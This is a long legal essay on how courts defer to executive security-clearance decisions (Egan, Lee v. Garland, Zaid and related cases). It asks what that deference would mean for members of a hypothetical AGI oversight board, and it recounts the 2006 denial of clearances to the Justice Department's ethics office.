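Fisher counted more than 180 reported decisions that referred to *Egan* and found no consistent approach among them. Some judges treated it as a case about a statute, while others read it as barring any court from reviewing clearance decisions. One district judge quoted *Egan*'s language about "utmost deference" but ignored the condition in the next sentence. Executive officials had also begun citing the case to Congress. In a 2007 letter to the Speaker of the House, Attorney General Michael Mukasey cited it to claim that national security information is subject to the president's constitutional control. This should worry an AGI oversight board because it applies a decision about a shipyard laborer to people whose job is to check the executive.

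Fisher is convincing about how little the Court formally decided, but less so when he treats the constitutional passages as a digression. Blackmun put them before his detailed analysis of the statute, and wrote that the statute "fortified" a conclusion he had already reached. A judge who gives these passages weight is following the order of the opinion's argument, but would still have to account for the condition about Congress, which appears in the same discussion.

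### From one board to the federal courts

Lower courts soon held that the decision also limited their own review. In 1990 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that judges could not review the Defense Department's revocation of a clearance. Other circuits then applied the rule to laws that protect workers in general. In *Ryan v. Reno* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that an employee could not use Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employment discrimination, to challenge a job decision that rested on a clearance denial. The court reasoned that it could not decide whether the agency's stated reason was honest without examining the merits of the denial.

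The rule can apply even when an agency never formally denies a clearance, as Judge Wynn's opinion in *Mowery v. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency* (2022) shows. Nathan Mowery had a Top Secret clearance and worked for the agency as a contractor. In 2016 it offered him a staff job on assignment to the CIA, which required its own medical and psychological screening. A CIA psychologist asked whether he drank alcohol. Mowery answered that he hadn't had a drink for two years because of his religious views and conversion to Islam. By his account, the psychologist then questioned him about his religion in more detail than about anything else. Several months later the CIA told him by email that it would not continue processing him, that he could not appeal, and that this was not a clearance denial.

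Mowery sued for religious discrimination and retaliation. He argued that *Egan* protects decisions and that the CIA had declined to make one. He warned that if courts also protected a refusal to decide, agencies could avoid both lawsuits and internal appeals by not issuing a denial. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, ruled against him. Wynn focused on the kind of judgment the CIA had made and gave little weight to what it was called. He drew on earlier rulings about the Human Reliability Program, which the Department of Energy uses to screen people who work with nuclear materials. In one of those rulings, the Tenth Circuit had asked whether the authority came from the president's constitutional powers, whether the decision involved national security, and whether it required predicting someone's future conduct. Wynn recognized an exception for "a specific mandate from Congress" but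 found no such mandate in Title VII.

In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit reached a similar result in *Shiba v. Mullin* (Sykes, 2026). US Citizenship and Immigration Services had tentatively offered Dored Shiba a job, but his background investigation stalled, and the agency withdrew the offer after about a year. Shiba claimed that officials had held up his clearance in retaliation for earlier complaints, including a disability discrimination lawsuit. The court held that an indefinite delay amounting to a denial is protected from judicial review in the same way as a denial. Under this ruling, an agency could leave the clearance applications of all five members of a new oversight board pending for a year, and the members could not get a judge to examine why.

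Several courts, including the trial court in Shiba's case and the Fourth Circuit in Mowery's, had concluded that *Egan* deprived courts of jurisdiction, the legal power to hear a case. Sykes disagreed. She found no support for this in Blackmun's opinion, which used the word "jurisdiction" to describe the Board's authority, not the courts'. She compared the *Egan* rule to the rule that consular officers' visa decisions are final, which the Supreme Court does not treat as jurisdictional. On her reading, a court can hear a suit like Shiba's but must accept the executive's clearance decision as conclusive.

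She added that the distinction makes no practical difference. It might matter slightly if the government's lawyers failed to raise *Egan*, though that is unlikely when an administration is trying to exclude a board. Judges must check their own jurisdiction even when no party raises it, but parties can usually forfeit other defenses by not raising them. Sykes wrote that a court must dismiss a claim where the bar "has been raised and applies".

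### Claims under the Constitution

Egan, Mowery and Shiba all relied on statutes. The Constitution might seem a better basis for a suit, since Congress cannot repeal it and the president must obey it. The Supreme Court gave this idea some support a few months after *Egan*, in *Webster v. Doe* (1988). A longtime CIA employee with an excellent record had told the agency that he was gay, and its director fired him as a security risk. Singh explains in *National Security or Nothing to See?*, an essay for a Stanford Law Review symposium, that the Court let the employee pursue his constitutional claims. Under the Court's ruling, Congress must be clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing such claims. The justices added that the trial judge could limit what the CIA had to disclose.

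For years the D.C. Circuit avoided deciding whether *Webster* or *Egan* governs a constitutional challenge to the loss of a clearance. *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* (Goldberg, 2022), an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, argued that an exception was emerging for well-supported constitutional claims. Judge Katsas's opinion in *Lee v. Garland* (2024) rejected such an exception in the D.C. Circuit, where a board based in Washington would probably sue.

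Jason Lee, an American citizen of Chinese ancestry, joined the FBI in 2003 and received a Top Secret clearance. He failed polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014, and the FBI revoked the clearance. He appealed to a Justice Department committee, which ordered a third test in 2018. Before it began, Lee admitted that he had been a source for media articles about FBI polygraph practices he considered improper. The test ended when he refused to answer more questions about what he had told the media. The committee upheld the revocation, and the FBI fired him because his job required a clearance. Lee sued, claiming that officials discriminated against him because of his race and national origin and retaliated against him for protected speech.

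All of Lee's claims failed. Katsas acknowledged that the constitutional question was "difficult" and that *Egan* and *Webster* seemed to be in tension. He distinguished them by the source of the official's power. In *Webster*, a statute had given the CIA director the power to fire employees, whereas control of access to secrets is a core power that the president holds under the Constitution. Katsas therefore applied the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain issues to Congress and the president. He held that Lee's claims were nonjusticiable, so no court could decide them, however strong they were.

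Katsas gave two main reasons. *Egan* had already established that the Constitution commits clearance decisions to the executive branch. Judges also have no workable standard for reviewing a prediction about someone's loyalty and discretion. Lee complained, for instance, that an examiner had questioned him about his exposure to various Chinese dialects. To call those questions discriminatory, a court would have to decide whether they were relevant to his access to secrets, and Katsas thought that decision belonged to the executive.

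The opinion also contains a clear-statement rule, under which courts read a statute as limiting the president's power over clearances only if it does so plainly. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a short commentary on the case, observes that the court's reasoning is broader than the rule it finally applied. *Webster* has a clear-statement rule too, but with the opposite effect. It let an employee sue when the statute did not mention constitutional claims, while *Lee* barred the employee's suit when Congress had not addressed clearances.

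Katsas left open whether Congress can limit the president's control over clearances. He ended by noting that Congress had tried neither to restrict clearance decisions nor to let judges review them, which he would not have needed to mention if the president's control were absolute. But he said only that a clear statement from Congress is necessary "at a minimum", so the government can still argue in a later case that even a clear statute goes too far.

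Singh accepts that judges should not redo an agency's assessment of risk, but argues that they can still decide whether officials discriminated or retaliated, as they do in other cases. She says *Lee* erased a distinction that courts had consistently respected. The earlier cases seem less consistent than she suggests. Katsas cites some in which his own court had left the question open. In 2013 the Fourth Circuit dismissed a former intelligence employee's constitutional claims as a disguised attack on the merits, Courthouse News reported. *Lee* ruled out an argument that many plaintiffs had hoped to use, though few had won with it.

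### Where the rule stops

*Egan* does not cover every decision connected to national security. Roman Gonzales worked for a contractor named Battelle as a guard at the Idaho National Laboratory, where the government stores spent nuclear fuel. For years he had taken prescribed opiates for a back injury, with his employer's knowledge and without trouble at work. In 2018 Battelle revoked the fitness certificate that guards must hold and soon dismissed him. A jury found that Battelle had retaliated against him and had discriminated against him because it regarded him as disabled. Battelle argued that a nuclear guard's fitness was a security matter that courts could not review.

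The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC* (2026), one week before the ruling in Shiba's case. Judge Christen wrote for the court that *Egan* protects judgments about whether a person might disclose secrets. The fitness rules cover matters such as a guard's hearing, eyesight and ability to run half a mile in 4 minutes and 40 seconds. The Sixth Circuit had ruled the same way in 2016 in the case of a nuclear guard who failed a lung test.

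Gonzales also held a certificate under the Human Reliability Program, which Battelle had temporarily suspended. Christen suggested that courts could not review a final revocation of this certificate by the Department of Energy. But the department had kept that decision for itself, and Battelle never asked it to decide, so the company could not claim the same protection. She distinguished an older case in which the Air Force had expressly delegated clearance decisions to a contractor. If a company ran an AGI project under a government contract and its managers shut out the computer scientist on their own initiative, a court might well hear her case, but it probably would not if they acted under authority that an agency had delegated to them.

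Courts have found a few other limits to *Egan*. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit declined to apply it to a supervisor who had revoked an employee's access to a building, because nobody with delegated authority over clearances had made a considered prediction about the employee. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit allowed employees to challenge the questions that officials ask clearance applicants about drug use and mental health, although the employees then lost. Katsas preserved that exception because those employees objected to the questions, not to anyone's clearance decision.

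A fourth limit is less settled. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the D.C. Circuit allowed an FBI employee to sue over security reports about him if his colleagues had known the reports were false. Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dissented, and Sykes doubted in 2026 that the exception is compatible with *Egan*. The exception could help a board member if a project manager invented an accusation against her. But the employee in *Rattigan* had kept his clearance, so the case gives little reason to think a court would restore hers.

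### Why judges defer

Judges have good reasons to be cautious about reviewing clearance decisions. A clearance official has to predict what someone might do under pressure, rather than decide what someone did, as a court does in most trials, and may turn down a person who has done nothing wrong. Later events seldom reveal a mistaken denial, because someone who never sees the secrets cannot leak them. The official must also decide how much risk to accept. A mistaken denial may end one person's career, while a mistaken approval could give a foreign government the design of a weapon or the weights of a frontier model. Blackmun did not think an outside body could set the acceptable margin of error.

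Judges may also know less than the officials whose decisions they review. If the doubt about an employee came from an informant abroad, the agency might have to choose between exposing the informant and losing the case. Katsas cites an 1827 decision in which the Supreme Court worried that evidence supporting a president's decision might reveal state secrets.

White had already answered some of this in his dissent. He wrote that the Merit Systems Protection Board routinely judged employees' loyalty and trustworthiness and could inspect secret documents in private. Courts had decided clearance cases before 1988 without any documented harm to national security, and Egan's case did not appear to involve any sensitive information. These points are strong when an agency denies a clearance to a man with a criminal record, but weaker when it relies on secret intelligence, because a judge who reads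 the file in private still has to decide how far to trust the source.

Deference seems easier to justify in Lee's case than it would be for a whole oversight board. A failed polygraph raises a real question about risk that judges have no special skill in answering. If a president revoked the clearances of all five board members the day after they vetoed a training run, a judge could suspect retaliation without knowing much about espionage. But *Lee* makes no exception for suspicious timing. In May 2026, a government lawyer defending President Trump's orders against law firms told the D.C. Circuit that courts could not review a revocation even if it punished someone for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe, according to *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026).

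### How the doctrine would apply to a board member

The computer scientist could not expect a court to decide whether she was a security risk. In the D.C., Fourth and Seventh Circuits, she also could not claim under a general employment law that the stated reason was a pretext. In the D.C. Circuit, *Lee* would also block a claim that officials had revoked her clearance because of her speech or her ancestry. She would have a better chance with a complaint about procedure, but if she won, the agency could repeat the process correctly and reach the same result.

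Her office might give her an argument that Egan, Mowery, Shiba, Lee and Gonzales lacked. They were employees, contractors or applicants who had lost work. She would still have her post, and she would complain that the president had prevented her from doing a job that Congress created and protected. Blackmun wrote about the president's power to decide who is trustworthy enough to hold an executive branch position that gives access to secrets. He did not consider an officer whom the president cannot freely dismiss, or a body whose legal duty is to read those secrets.

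The law that created the board would also be far more specific than the ones in these cases, because it would address one board's access to one project. Katsas applied his clear-statement rule to "generally applicable statutes" such as Title VII, which covers millions of jobs and does not mention clearances. None of these courts had to decide how explicit a law like the board's would need to be, or whether a president could refuse to follow it.

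It is also uncertain whether *Egan* covers ways of excluding someone other than denying or revoking a clearance. An official who denies the computer scientist a need-to-know, or declines to read her in to a special access program because her work does not require it, is deciding what her duties require rather than predicting whether she will leak anything. Judges interpret duties set by statute all the time, so such a refusal could fail the last of the Tenth Circuit's three questions. The government would reply that *Egan* gives agencies broad discretion over who may have access to classified information, whatever their reason for refusing it. That reply might succeed, but an administration that relied on need-to-know could not argue that judges are unqualified to predict whom to trust.

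## Can courts undo a revocation made to punish or exclude?

*Lee v. Garland* seems to leave little room for a lawsuit over a vindictive revocation, but Jason Lee lost his clearance through the ordinary process, with polygraph tests and an appeal to a committee. In 2025 President Trump took away clearances without that process, and five trial judges in Washington, D.C., held that courts could review what he had done. The most useful of these cases for an AGI oversight board is *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, in which a lawyer won back his clearance in December 2025. The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

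### The revocation of Mark Zaid's clearance

Mark Zaid represents intelligence officers, soldiers and other federal employees in disputes with the government. This work often requires him to read classified documents, and he had held a clearance for more than twenty years. In 2019 he represented the whistleblower whose complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump showed Zaid's photograph at a rally, called him a "sleazeball" and later said that he should be sued, "maybe for treason". Judge Amir Ali recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

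In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of a group of FBI employees who had investigated the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Four days later a news outlet reported that the president planned to revoke Zaid's clearance. In March Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced on social media that she had revoked it. On March 22 the president issued a memorandum that listed people whose access to classified information was "no longer in the national interest" and told every agency head to revoke their clearances. The memorandum, which also covered Joe Biden and Hillary Clinton, targeted 14 individuals besides Zaid, according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). The ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) names Kamala Harris, Elizabeth Cheney and New York's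 attorney general, Letitia James, among them, and says the list also included the rest of Biden's family.

Several agencies then wrote to tell Zaid that they had revoked his clearance, so he could no longer read a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file. Nobody had investigated him, given him reasons or let him reply, and the government's lawyer later admitted in court that the agencies had used no individual process.

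Zaid sued on May 5, 2025, and on May 21 he asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that protects one side while a case continues. The government asked Judge Ali to dismiss the suit, arguing that courts may not review clearance decisions. At a June hearing, according to Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*, Ali questioned the government's lawyer about a hypothetical president who stripped lawyers of their clearances for being Catholic. Ali granted the injunction on December 23.

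### Why the judge thought he could hear the case

Ali accepted that no court may decide whether Zaid is a security risk. He relied on the difference between that judgment and the methods officials use to reach it. Judge Randolph of the D.C. Circuit had explained the difference in *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg*, the 1993 case about questions on drug use and mental health. Randolph wrote that even if the president had unlimited power to choose which employees see secrets, the government still could not conduct random searches without warrants to find out about those employees. A court could stop the searches without deciding who deserved a clearance.

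Ali thought Zaid's complaint was of the same kind. No adjudicator had judged Zaid, so he was not disputing an adjudicator's decision. The government replied that the memorandum was the president's individual assessment of Zaid, but Ali found no sign of such an assessment. The memorandum never mentioned national security, and he thought "national interest" was a much vaguer standard. It also contained no prediction about whether Zaid would keep secrets, which is the kind of judgment that courts must leave alone under *Egan*.

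Ali still had to address *Lee*, which binds every trial judge in Washington. He read it as a case about the reasons for a decision that the Justice Department had reached through its usual process. Katsas had cited *Greenberg* with approval in *Lee*, so Ali concluded that courts could still hear claims about how a decision was made. He also complained that the government's main brief had left out *Greenberg* and *Rattigan*, the two D.C. Circuit cases that hurt its position most.

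Four of his colleagues had already used similar reasoning in cases about law firms. In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders singled out firms that had investigated or sued him or had worked for Democratic causes, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. They directed agencies to review the clearances of the firms' employees, end government contracts where they lawfully could, and limit the employees' access to government buildings. All four firms won permanent injunctions in May and June 2025.

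Judge Howell, who decided the Perkins Coie case, treated the order as a policy applied to a group, and held that a court could review such a policy without evaluating anyone in the group. Singh calls this a "limited workaround" for *Lee*. The description also fits Ali's ruling, since both rulings depend on the president having skipped individual review. Their reasoning would not cover a case where the president told an agency to review each person and waited for the result.

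The distinction between method and reasons is also less clear than Ali suggested. Zaid's claim that he received no hearing is clearly about method. His claim that the president was punishing him for the clients he represented is about why he lost the clearance, and Lee had made a similar free-speech claim and failed. Ali answered that the president had retaliated by denying Zaid the normal process. On that reasoning, the denial of process is the injury and the motive only explains it. An appeals court could accept that, but it could also decide that the free-speech claim is essentially the one that failed in *Lee*.

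### Which of Zaid's claims would help a board member?

If a one-page memorandum revoked every board member's clearance after the board vetoed a training run, the computer scientist could use Ali's reasoning to get her case heard. She would then need a claim that fits her situation, and some of Zaid's claims would fit it badly.

Under the First Amendment, Zaid had to show that the Constitution protected what he had done, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from doing it again, and that his conduct caused the response. The government barely contested the first two points. On the third, it suggested that the president might have wanted to protect classified information. Ali did not find this credible and concluded that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the only reason for the revocation.

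The computer scientist could probably prove the motive just as easily, but her veto may not count as protected speech. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Voting on a training run would be the core of her duties. She would have a stronger claim if the president had punished her for an article she wrote as a private citizen, although the government would then say it doubted her discretion.

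For his due process claim, Zaid had to show that the government had changed his legal or professional status and damaged his reputation. The revocation had made much of his practice impossible, and he had turned clients away. As for his reputation, Gabbard's office had issued a press release saying that the people on the list had "abused public trust for political purposes". Ali agreed with the government that a revocation alone does not stigmatize anyone. The computer scientist would have a stronger case if the president insulted her on television. If the administration kept quiet, she would have trouble meeting either requirement. She would still have her office and salary, and she might have a university job to return to.

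Zaid also won on a claim he made on behalf of his clients, who have a Fifth Amendment right to a lawyer of their choice. A board has no clients, so its members could not use this claim.

The most useful claim for a member whose clearance is revoked may be one under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law". Zaid argued that the agencies had broken executive orders and their own regulations, which promise written reasons and a chance to respond. The agencies did not deny this, but said the president's memorandum had superseded the rules. Judge Ali pointed out that the memorandum told agencies to act "consistent with existing law", and he let the claim go forward without finally deciding it. Executive Order 12968 creates no enforceable right, but on this approach a member can still use it as evidence that an agency acted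 unlawfully. The next memorandum could avoid the problem by stating that it overrides the usual procedures.

Two more of Zaid's claims survived the motion to dismiss. He argued that "national interest" is too vague for anyone to know how to avoid losing a clearance, and that the memorandum was a bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes a named person without a trial. The government replied that the ban on bills of attainder applies only to legislatures. Ali doubted that the framers would have denied this power to Congress and left it to the president, though he acknowledged that most cases had involved legislatures. A memorandum that listed all five members of a board by name would be open to the same argument.

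### The two sides on appeal

The government appealed on January 6, 2026, in case No. 26-5009. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026), the government's opening brief called Ali's injunction an "extraordinary order" that overrode the president's judgment on national security. The government argued that the Constitution gives clearance decisions to the executive branch and that judges have no standards for evaluating them, even when a plaintiff presents the challenge as a constitutional claim.

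The law-firm appeals raised the same issue. The Justice Department was ready to drop them in March 2026 but abruptly changed its mind. Woodward and Kambli (2026), in *Brief for Appellants*, write that courts "cannot tell the President how to handle national security clearances". They argue that the orders addressed risks the firms posed, and that no firm could claim its employees should keep their clearances after the president had found this contrary to the national interest. They also list nine firms that agreed to change their practices and provide free legal work. These agreements show that a threat to clearances, contracts and building access can succeed even when the firms that go to court win.

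The government has a serious argument. A president can rewrite the procedures in Order 12968, and if he has the power to decide personally who sees secrets, it is hard to say how much investigation a judge could require first. The Constitution does not mention procedures such as polygraphs or appeal panels. Ali's approach also creates an odd incentive, because a president who punishes someone openly can lose in court, while one who conducts a perfunctory individual review may not.

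Zaid's lawyers answer that a court has nothing to defer to in his case. Lowell, Hayes-Deats and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid*, point out that on appeal the government did not dispute Ali's finding that nobody had assessed their client. Adjudicators are supposed to consider the "whole person" and decide each case on its own merits. Instead, the lawyers argue, the president revoked the clearances of a group of perceived enemies, their lawyers and their relatives, and agencies treated his memorandum as an instruction to ignore their procedures. In a brief supporting Zaid, five civil liberties groups warned that if the government could punish lawyers this way, they would avoid politically sensitive clients, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026).

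The D.C. Circuit heard both sets of cases on May 14, 2026, before Chief Judge Srinivasan and Judges Pillard and Rao. Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who decided that anyone representing a Republican was a threat to national security and revoked all those lawyers' clearances. Abhishek Kambli, arguing for the government, agreed that no court could review this, Law & Crime reported. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and a change in the law. The government took the same position on revocations based on race or religion, according to Foretek.

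These answers are less extreme than they sound, because *Lee* already barred discrimination claims over revocations made through the usual process. The government wanted to extend that rule to decisions made without that process.

Abbe Lowell, Zaid's lawyer, told the judges that his client had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal. He said that an agency ordinarily begins the process and may eventually involve the president, but here the president had decided first and the agencies had carried out his decision. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Rao tested this argument with a hypothetical in which a president first revoked the existing orders and their procedures, then individually decided to revoke someone's clearance. Lowell said that a court could still examine how the president had done it. Rao replied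 that the substance of a revocation is "just not for the Article III courts", meaning the federal judiciary.

Her hypothetical matters more to a board than the facts of Zaid's case do. The president could sign a short order suspending the usual procedures for the board's five members, then find separately that each one could not be trusted with the project's secrets. A court that reviewed only the method might then have nothing to review. Even if the D.C. Circuit agrees with Ali in full, his distinction would protect a board mainly from a president who did not take the time to follow these steps.

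### Nine months, and then a new revocation

Zaid won his injunction nine months after the memorandum, and Ali delayed its effect for another three weeks, until January 13, 2026, so that the government could decide whether to appeal. A board with lawyers ready could avoid some of this delay by asking for an injunction within days, whereas Zaid waited two months. But most of the delay came after the hearing in June. In October the government opposed Zaid's proposal to move directly toward a final judgment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*.

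A lawyer who gets his clearance back after nine months can resume his practice, though he may have lost clients. A board might have lost its purpose by then, because the project could have trained the model that the members had vetoed and given it access to military networks. A judge could then restore the members' right to read about the model, but not their chance to decide whether it should be built and used. Members could ask a court to freeze the project while they sued, but that is a much larger request than Zaid's, and no judge in these cases has had to consider one like it.

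The injunction is also narrow. Ali protected only Zaid, not the others on the president's list, because the findings depended on Zaid's practice, clients and reputation. For an order to protect all five members of a board, each would therefore have to join the suit and prove a personal injury. The order also left agencies free to use the ordinary process to suspend or revoke Zaid's clearance for reasons unrelated to the memorandum. In January 2026 the government told the court that it would obey but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try again on new grounds (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*).

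A second revocation would be harder to fight than the first. Officials would have a file, a statement of reasons and perhaps an interview, so the case would look much more like *Lee*, which would bar the computer scientist's lawyers from arguing that the new reasons were a pretext. Zaid's case would not help her if the project's managers left her clearance alone and denied her a need-to-know instead.

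Other revocations in the same period came with accusations about the people losing their clearances. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicizing intelligence, among other things. A year later the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, President Biden's Secretary of the Air Force.

The government has a better argument that courts must stay out when it makes an accusation about how someone handled intelligence than when it cites only the national interest, because the accusation sounds more like a judgment of trustworthiness. But an announcement covering 37 people still raises the question of whether anyone reviewed them individually. If a president accused a whole board of leaking, its members would want to ask the same question, and they would need the agency's records to answer it. Some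 of Gabbard's targets were still in government, so serving officials may also be at risk, not only a president's former opponents.

### Agencies that ignore their own rules

A board member might do better by arguing that an agency broke its own rules than by challenging its motive. In July 2026 a divided three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let fired intelligence officers appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The agencies had fired the officers because of their assignments on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and on accessibility. The majority held the agencies to their own rules for terminating employees. The government then asked the full court to review the decision, as reported in Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings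 Row*, so the ruling may not last.

The case is about jobs, not clearances, but it involves agencies that usually receive great deference, and it comes from the circuit that covers Virginia, where the CIA has its headquarters. The same court ruled against Nathan Mowery. The two results are compatible because Mowery wanted judges to examine the CIA's reasons for rejecting him, while the fired officers wanted the appeal that the rules already provided.

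The computer scientist should insist on the explanation and the appeal that Order 12968 promises. If she gets them, the agency must state a reason, which the board could show to Congress even if no judge would evaluate it. She could not count on getting her clearance back, and the agency head could still use the order's exceptions or amend the agency's own rules before acting against her.

### How judges treated security claims about AI

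None of these cases involved AI, and judges may react differently when the government's claim concerns a technology they find unfamiliar and alarming. The closest evidence comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but that case is about military suppliers and nobody lost a clearance.

Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for the weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights. After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. President Trump also banned its products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic claimed that it had lost billions of dollars and that the government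 was retaliating against it for its views on AI safety.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite rulings within about a month. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She also blocked the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

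Judge Katsas, who wrote *Lee*, also wrote the majority opinion in this case. He gave weight to Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* described the Pentagon as "justified in citing national security concerns".

The two designations rest on different laws, so both results could in theory be correct. On the retaliation claim, though, the judges considered much the same dispute and disagreed about what the government had done. A board member could take some encouragement from both courts' willingness to consider that claim. But Anthropic was challenging designations made under statutes, and neither court treated the government's appeal to national security as settling the case. In a clearance case before the D.C. Circuit, *Lee* might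 block her claim before any judge considered its merits.

She should worry more about what persuaded the majority. The Pentagon treated a company's safety restrictions as a security risk, and an AGI oversight board would exist to impose similar restrictions. A president could say that a board that vetoed a training run had left the country exposed to a rival, and that its members' judgment could no longer be trusted. This would be a poor reason to revoke a clearance, since a cautious vote is no evidence that someone will leak secrets. But a court that defers to the government's predictions about how AI might fail in wartime may also defer to its predictions about people who want to slow AI down.

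## Has control of clearances kept overseers out before?

Control of clearances has kept overseers out before, though never a board like the hypothetical one. In 2006 President George W. Bush stopped a Justice Department ethics inquiry by refusing its investigators access to a secret surveillance program. His White House had earlier run that program for about two years while keeping out most of the lawyers who would normally have checked its legality. Half a century before the inquiry, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the first atomic bomb, after years of disputes over his advice.

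It matters in each case whether officials refused a first clearance, withheld a read-in or revoked a clearance. Someone who loses a clearance usually finds out and can object, but someone left off a program's access list may never learn that the program exists.

### The Justice Department's ethics inquiry

In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA had been intercepting international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. President Bush had authorized the program in October 2001, and Justice Department lawyers had approved it. On January 9, 2006, Representative Maurice Hinchey and three other House Democrats asked the department's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) to investigate those lawyers.

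OPR is the department's internal ethics office, created in 1975 after the abuses of the Watergate era. It investigates misconduct by department lawyers, including in the legal advice they give. It was never a strong overseer. In a letter included in a file from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2006), Arlen Specter, the committee's Republican chairman, pointed out that OPR reported directly to the Attorney General and his deputy. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2014) later complained of OPR's "lack of independence from the Department's leadership".

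The Justice Department inspector general's office said it had no jurisdiction to review the domestic spying program's legality, according to Media Matters' *AP article on new DOJ probe of domestic spying program* (2006). Senator Arlen Specter concluded that if the Office of Professional Responsibility could not see the program, no one in the department could review the professional conduct of lawyers who gave advice on national security.

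Marshall Jarrett, who ran OPR, told Hinchey in early February that he had opened an investigation. CBS News reported that he had already begun asking for access to the program for himself and six of his staff. He grew more insistent in his memos to the Deputy Attorney General through March and April. "OPR has never been prevented from initiating or pursuing an investigation," he wrote in an April 21 memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Blocked Internal Justice Probe of Wiretaps*. On May 9 he learned that his request had been denied.

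He wrote to Hinchey the next day, "We have been unable to make any meaningful progress in our investigation," because OPR could not get clearances for the program. Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program* (2006) quotes the letter at length, and the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 109-528* (2006) quotes its conclusion that OPR had closed the case.

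For two months the public did not know who had refused to clear OPR. Democrats on the House committee could not tell whether it was the NSA or the Justice Department. On July 18, in the hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Department of Justice Oversight* (2007), Specter asked Attorney General Alberto Gonzales, who was under oath, whether the president himself had made the decision. Gonzales replied that the president made all decisions about access for people with no operational role in the program. The White House confirmed the same day that Bush had withheld the clearances.

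OPR's investigators probably already had ordinary clearances, though everyone involved used the word "clearances" for what they were refused. Jarrett wrote that his office had seen information "classified at the highest levels" in earlier inquiries, and nobody suggested that he or his staff were untrustworthy. They needed admission to one program, so the refusal looks much more like a withheld read-in than a failed background check, and it left them without a finding to appeal.

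### The reasons for refusing OPR

Gonzales said the president had decided that secrecy required "a strict limit" on access for non-operational reasons, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *President Blocked Probe of NSA Surveillance Program, Gonzales Says* (2006). He wrote that each additional clearance "increases the risk that national security might be compromised", according to a press report reposted on the Infowarrior mailing list as *Gonzales*. Tony Snow, the president's press secretary, said the program already had a legal review every 45 days and that OPR was not the proper office to conduct one.

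Further leaks were a real risk, since someone had already leaked details of the program to a newspaper and other parts were still secret. But OPR wanted access for only seven people, and the department had promptly cleared what Jarrett called "a large team of attorneys and agents" to find the source of the leak. It had also cleared lawyers to defend the program in court.

The administration could answer that it needed those people to protect the program and did not need an ethics inquiry. That is true, but it means access depended on whether someone's work was useful to the people running the program. Members of a White House civil liberties board were an exception, since they had also received access or a briefing.

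Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee offered a different defense, based on need-to-know. They argued that OPR investigates professional misconduct and that judging whether a Defense Department program was constitutional fell outside its role. The argument had some merit, because Jarrett's February letter described an inquiry that would cover whether the NSA's activities were "permissible under existing law", which sounds broader than legal ethics. But the letter also named the Justice Department's own role in authorizing the program, and the committee's report quotes a description of OPR's jurisdiction that includes legal advice. The majority had read the mandate narrowly and then found that OPR did not need the information. Officials could treat an AGI oversight board the same way if its statute described its duties loosely.

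The committee voted down a resolution asking for documents about the refusal. In January 2007, six months after Gonzales promised senators written answers, the Justice Department sent a letter that addressed whether anyone had denied OPR a clearance before. Salon (2007) described the refusal as the first in the office's history.

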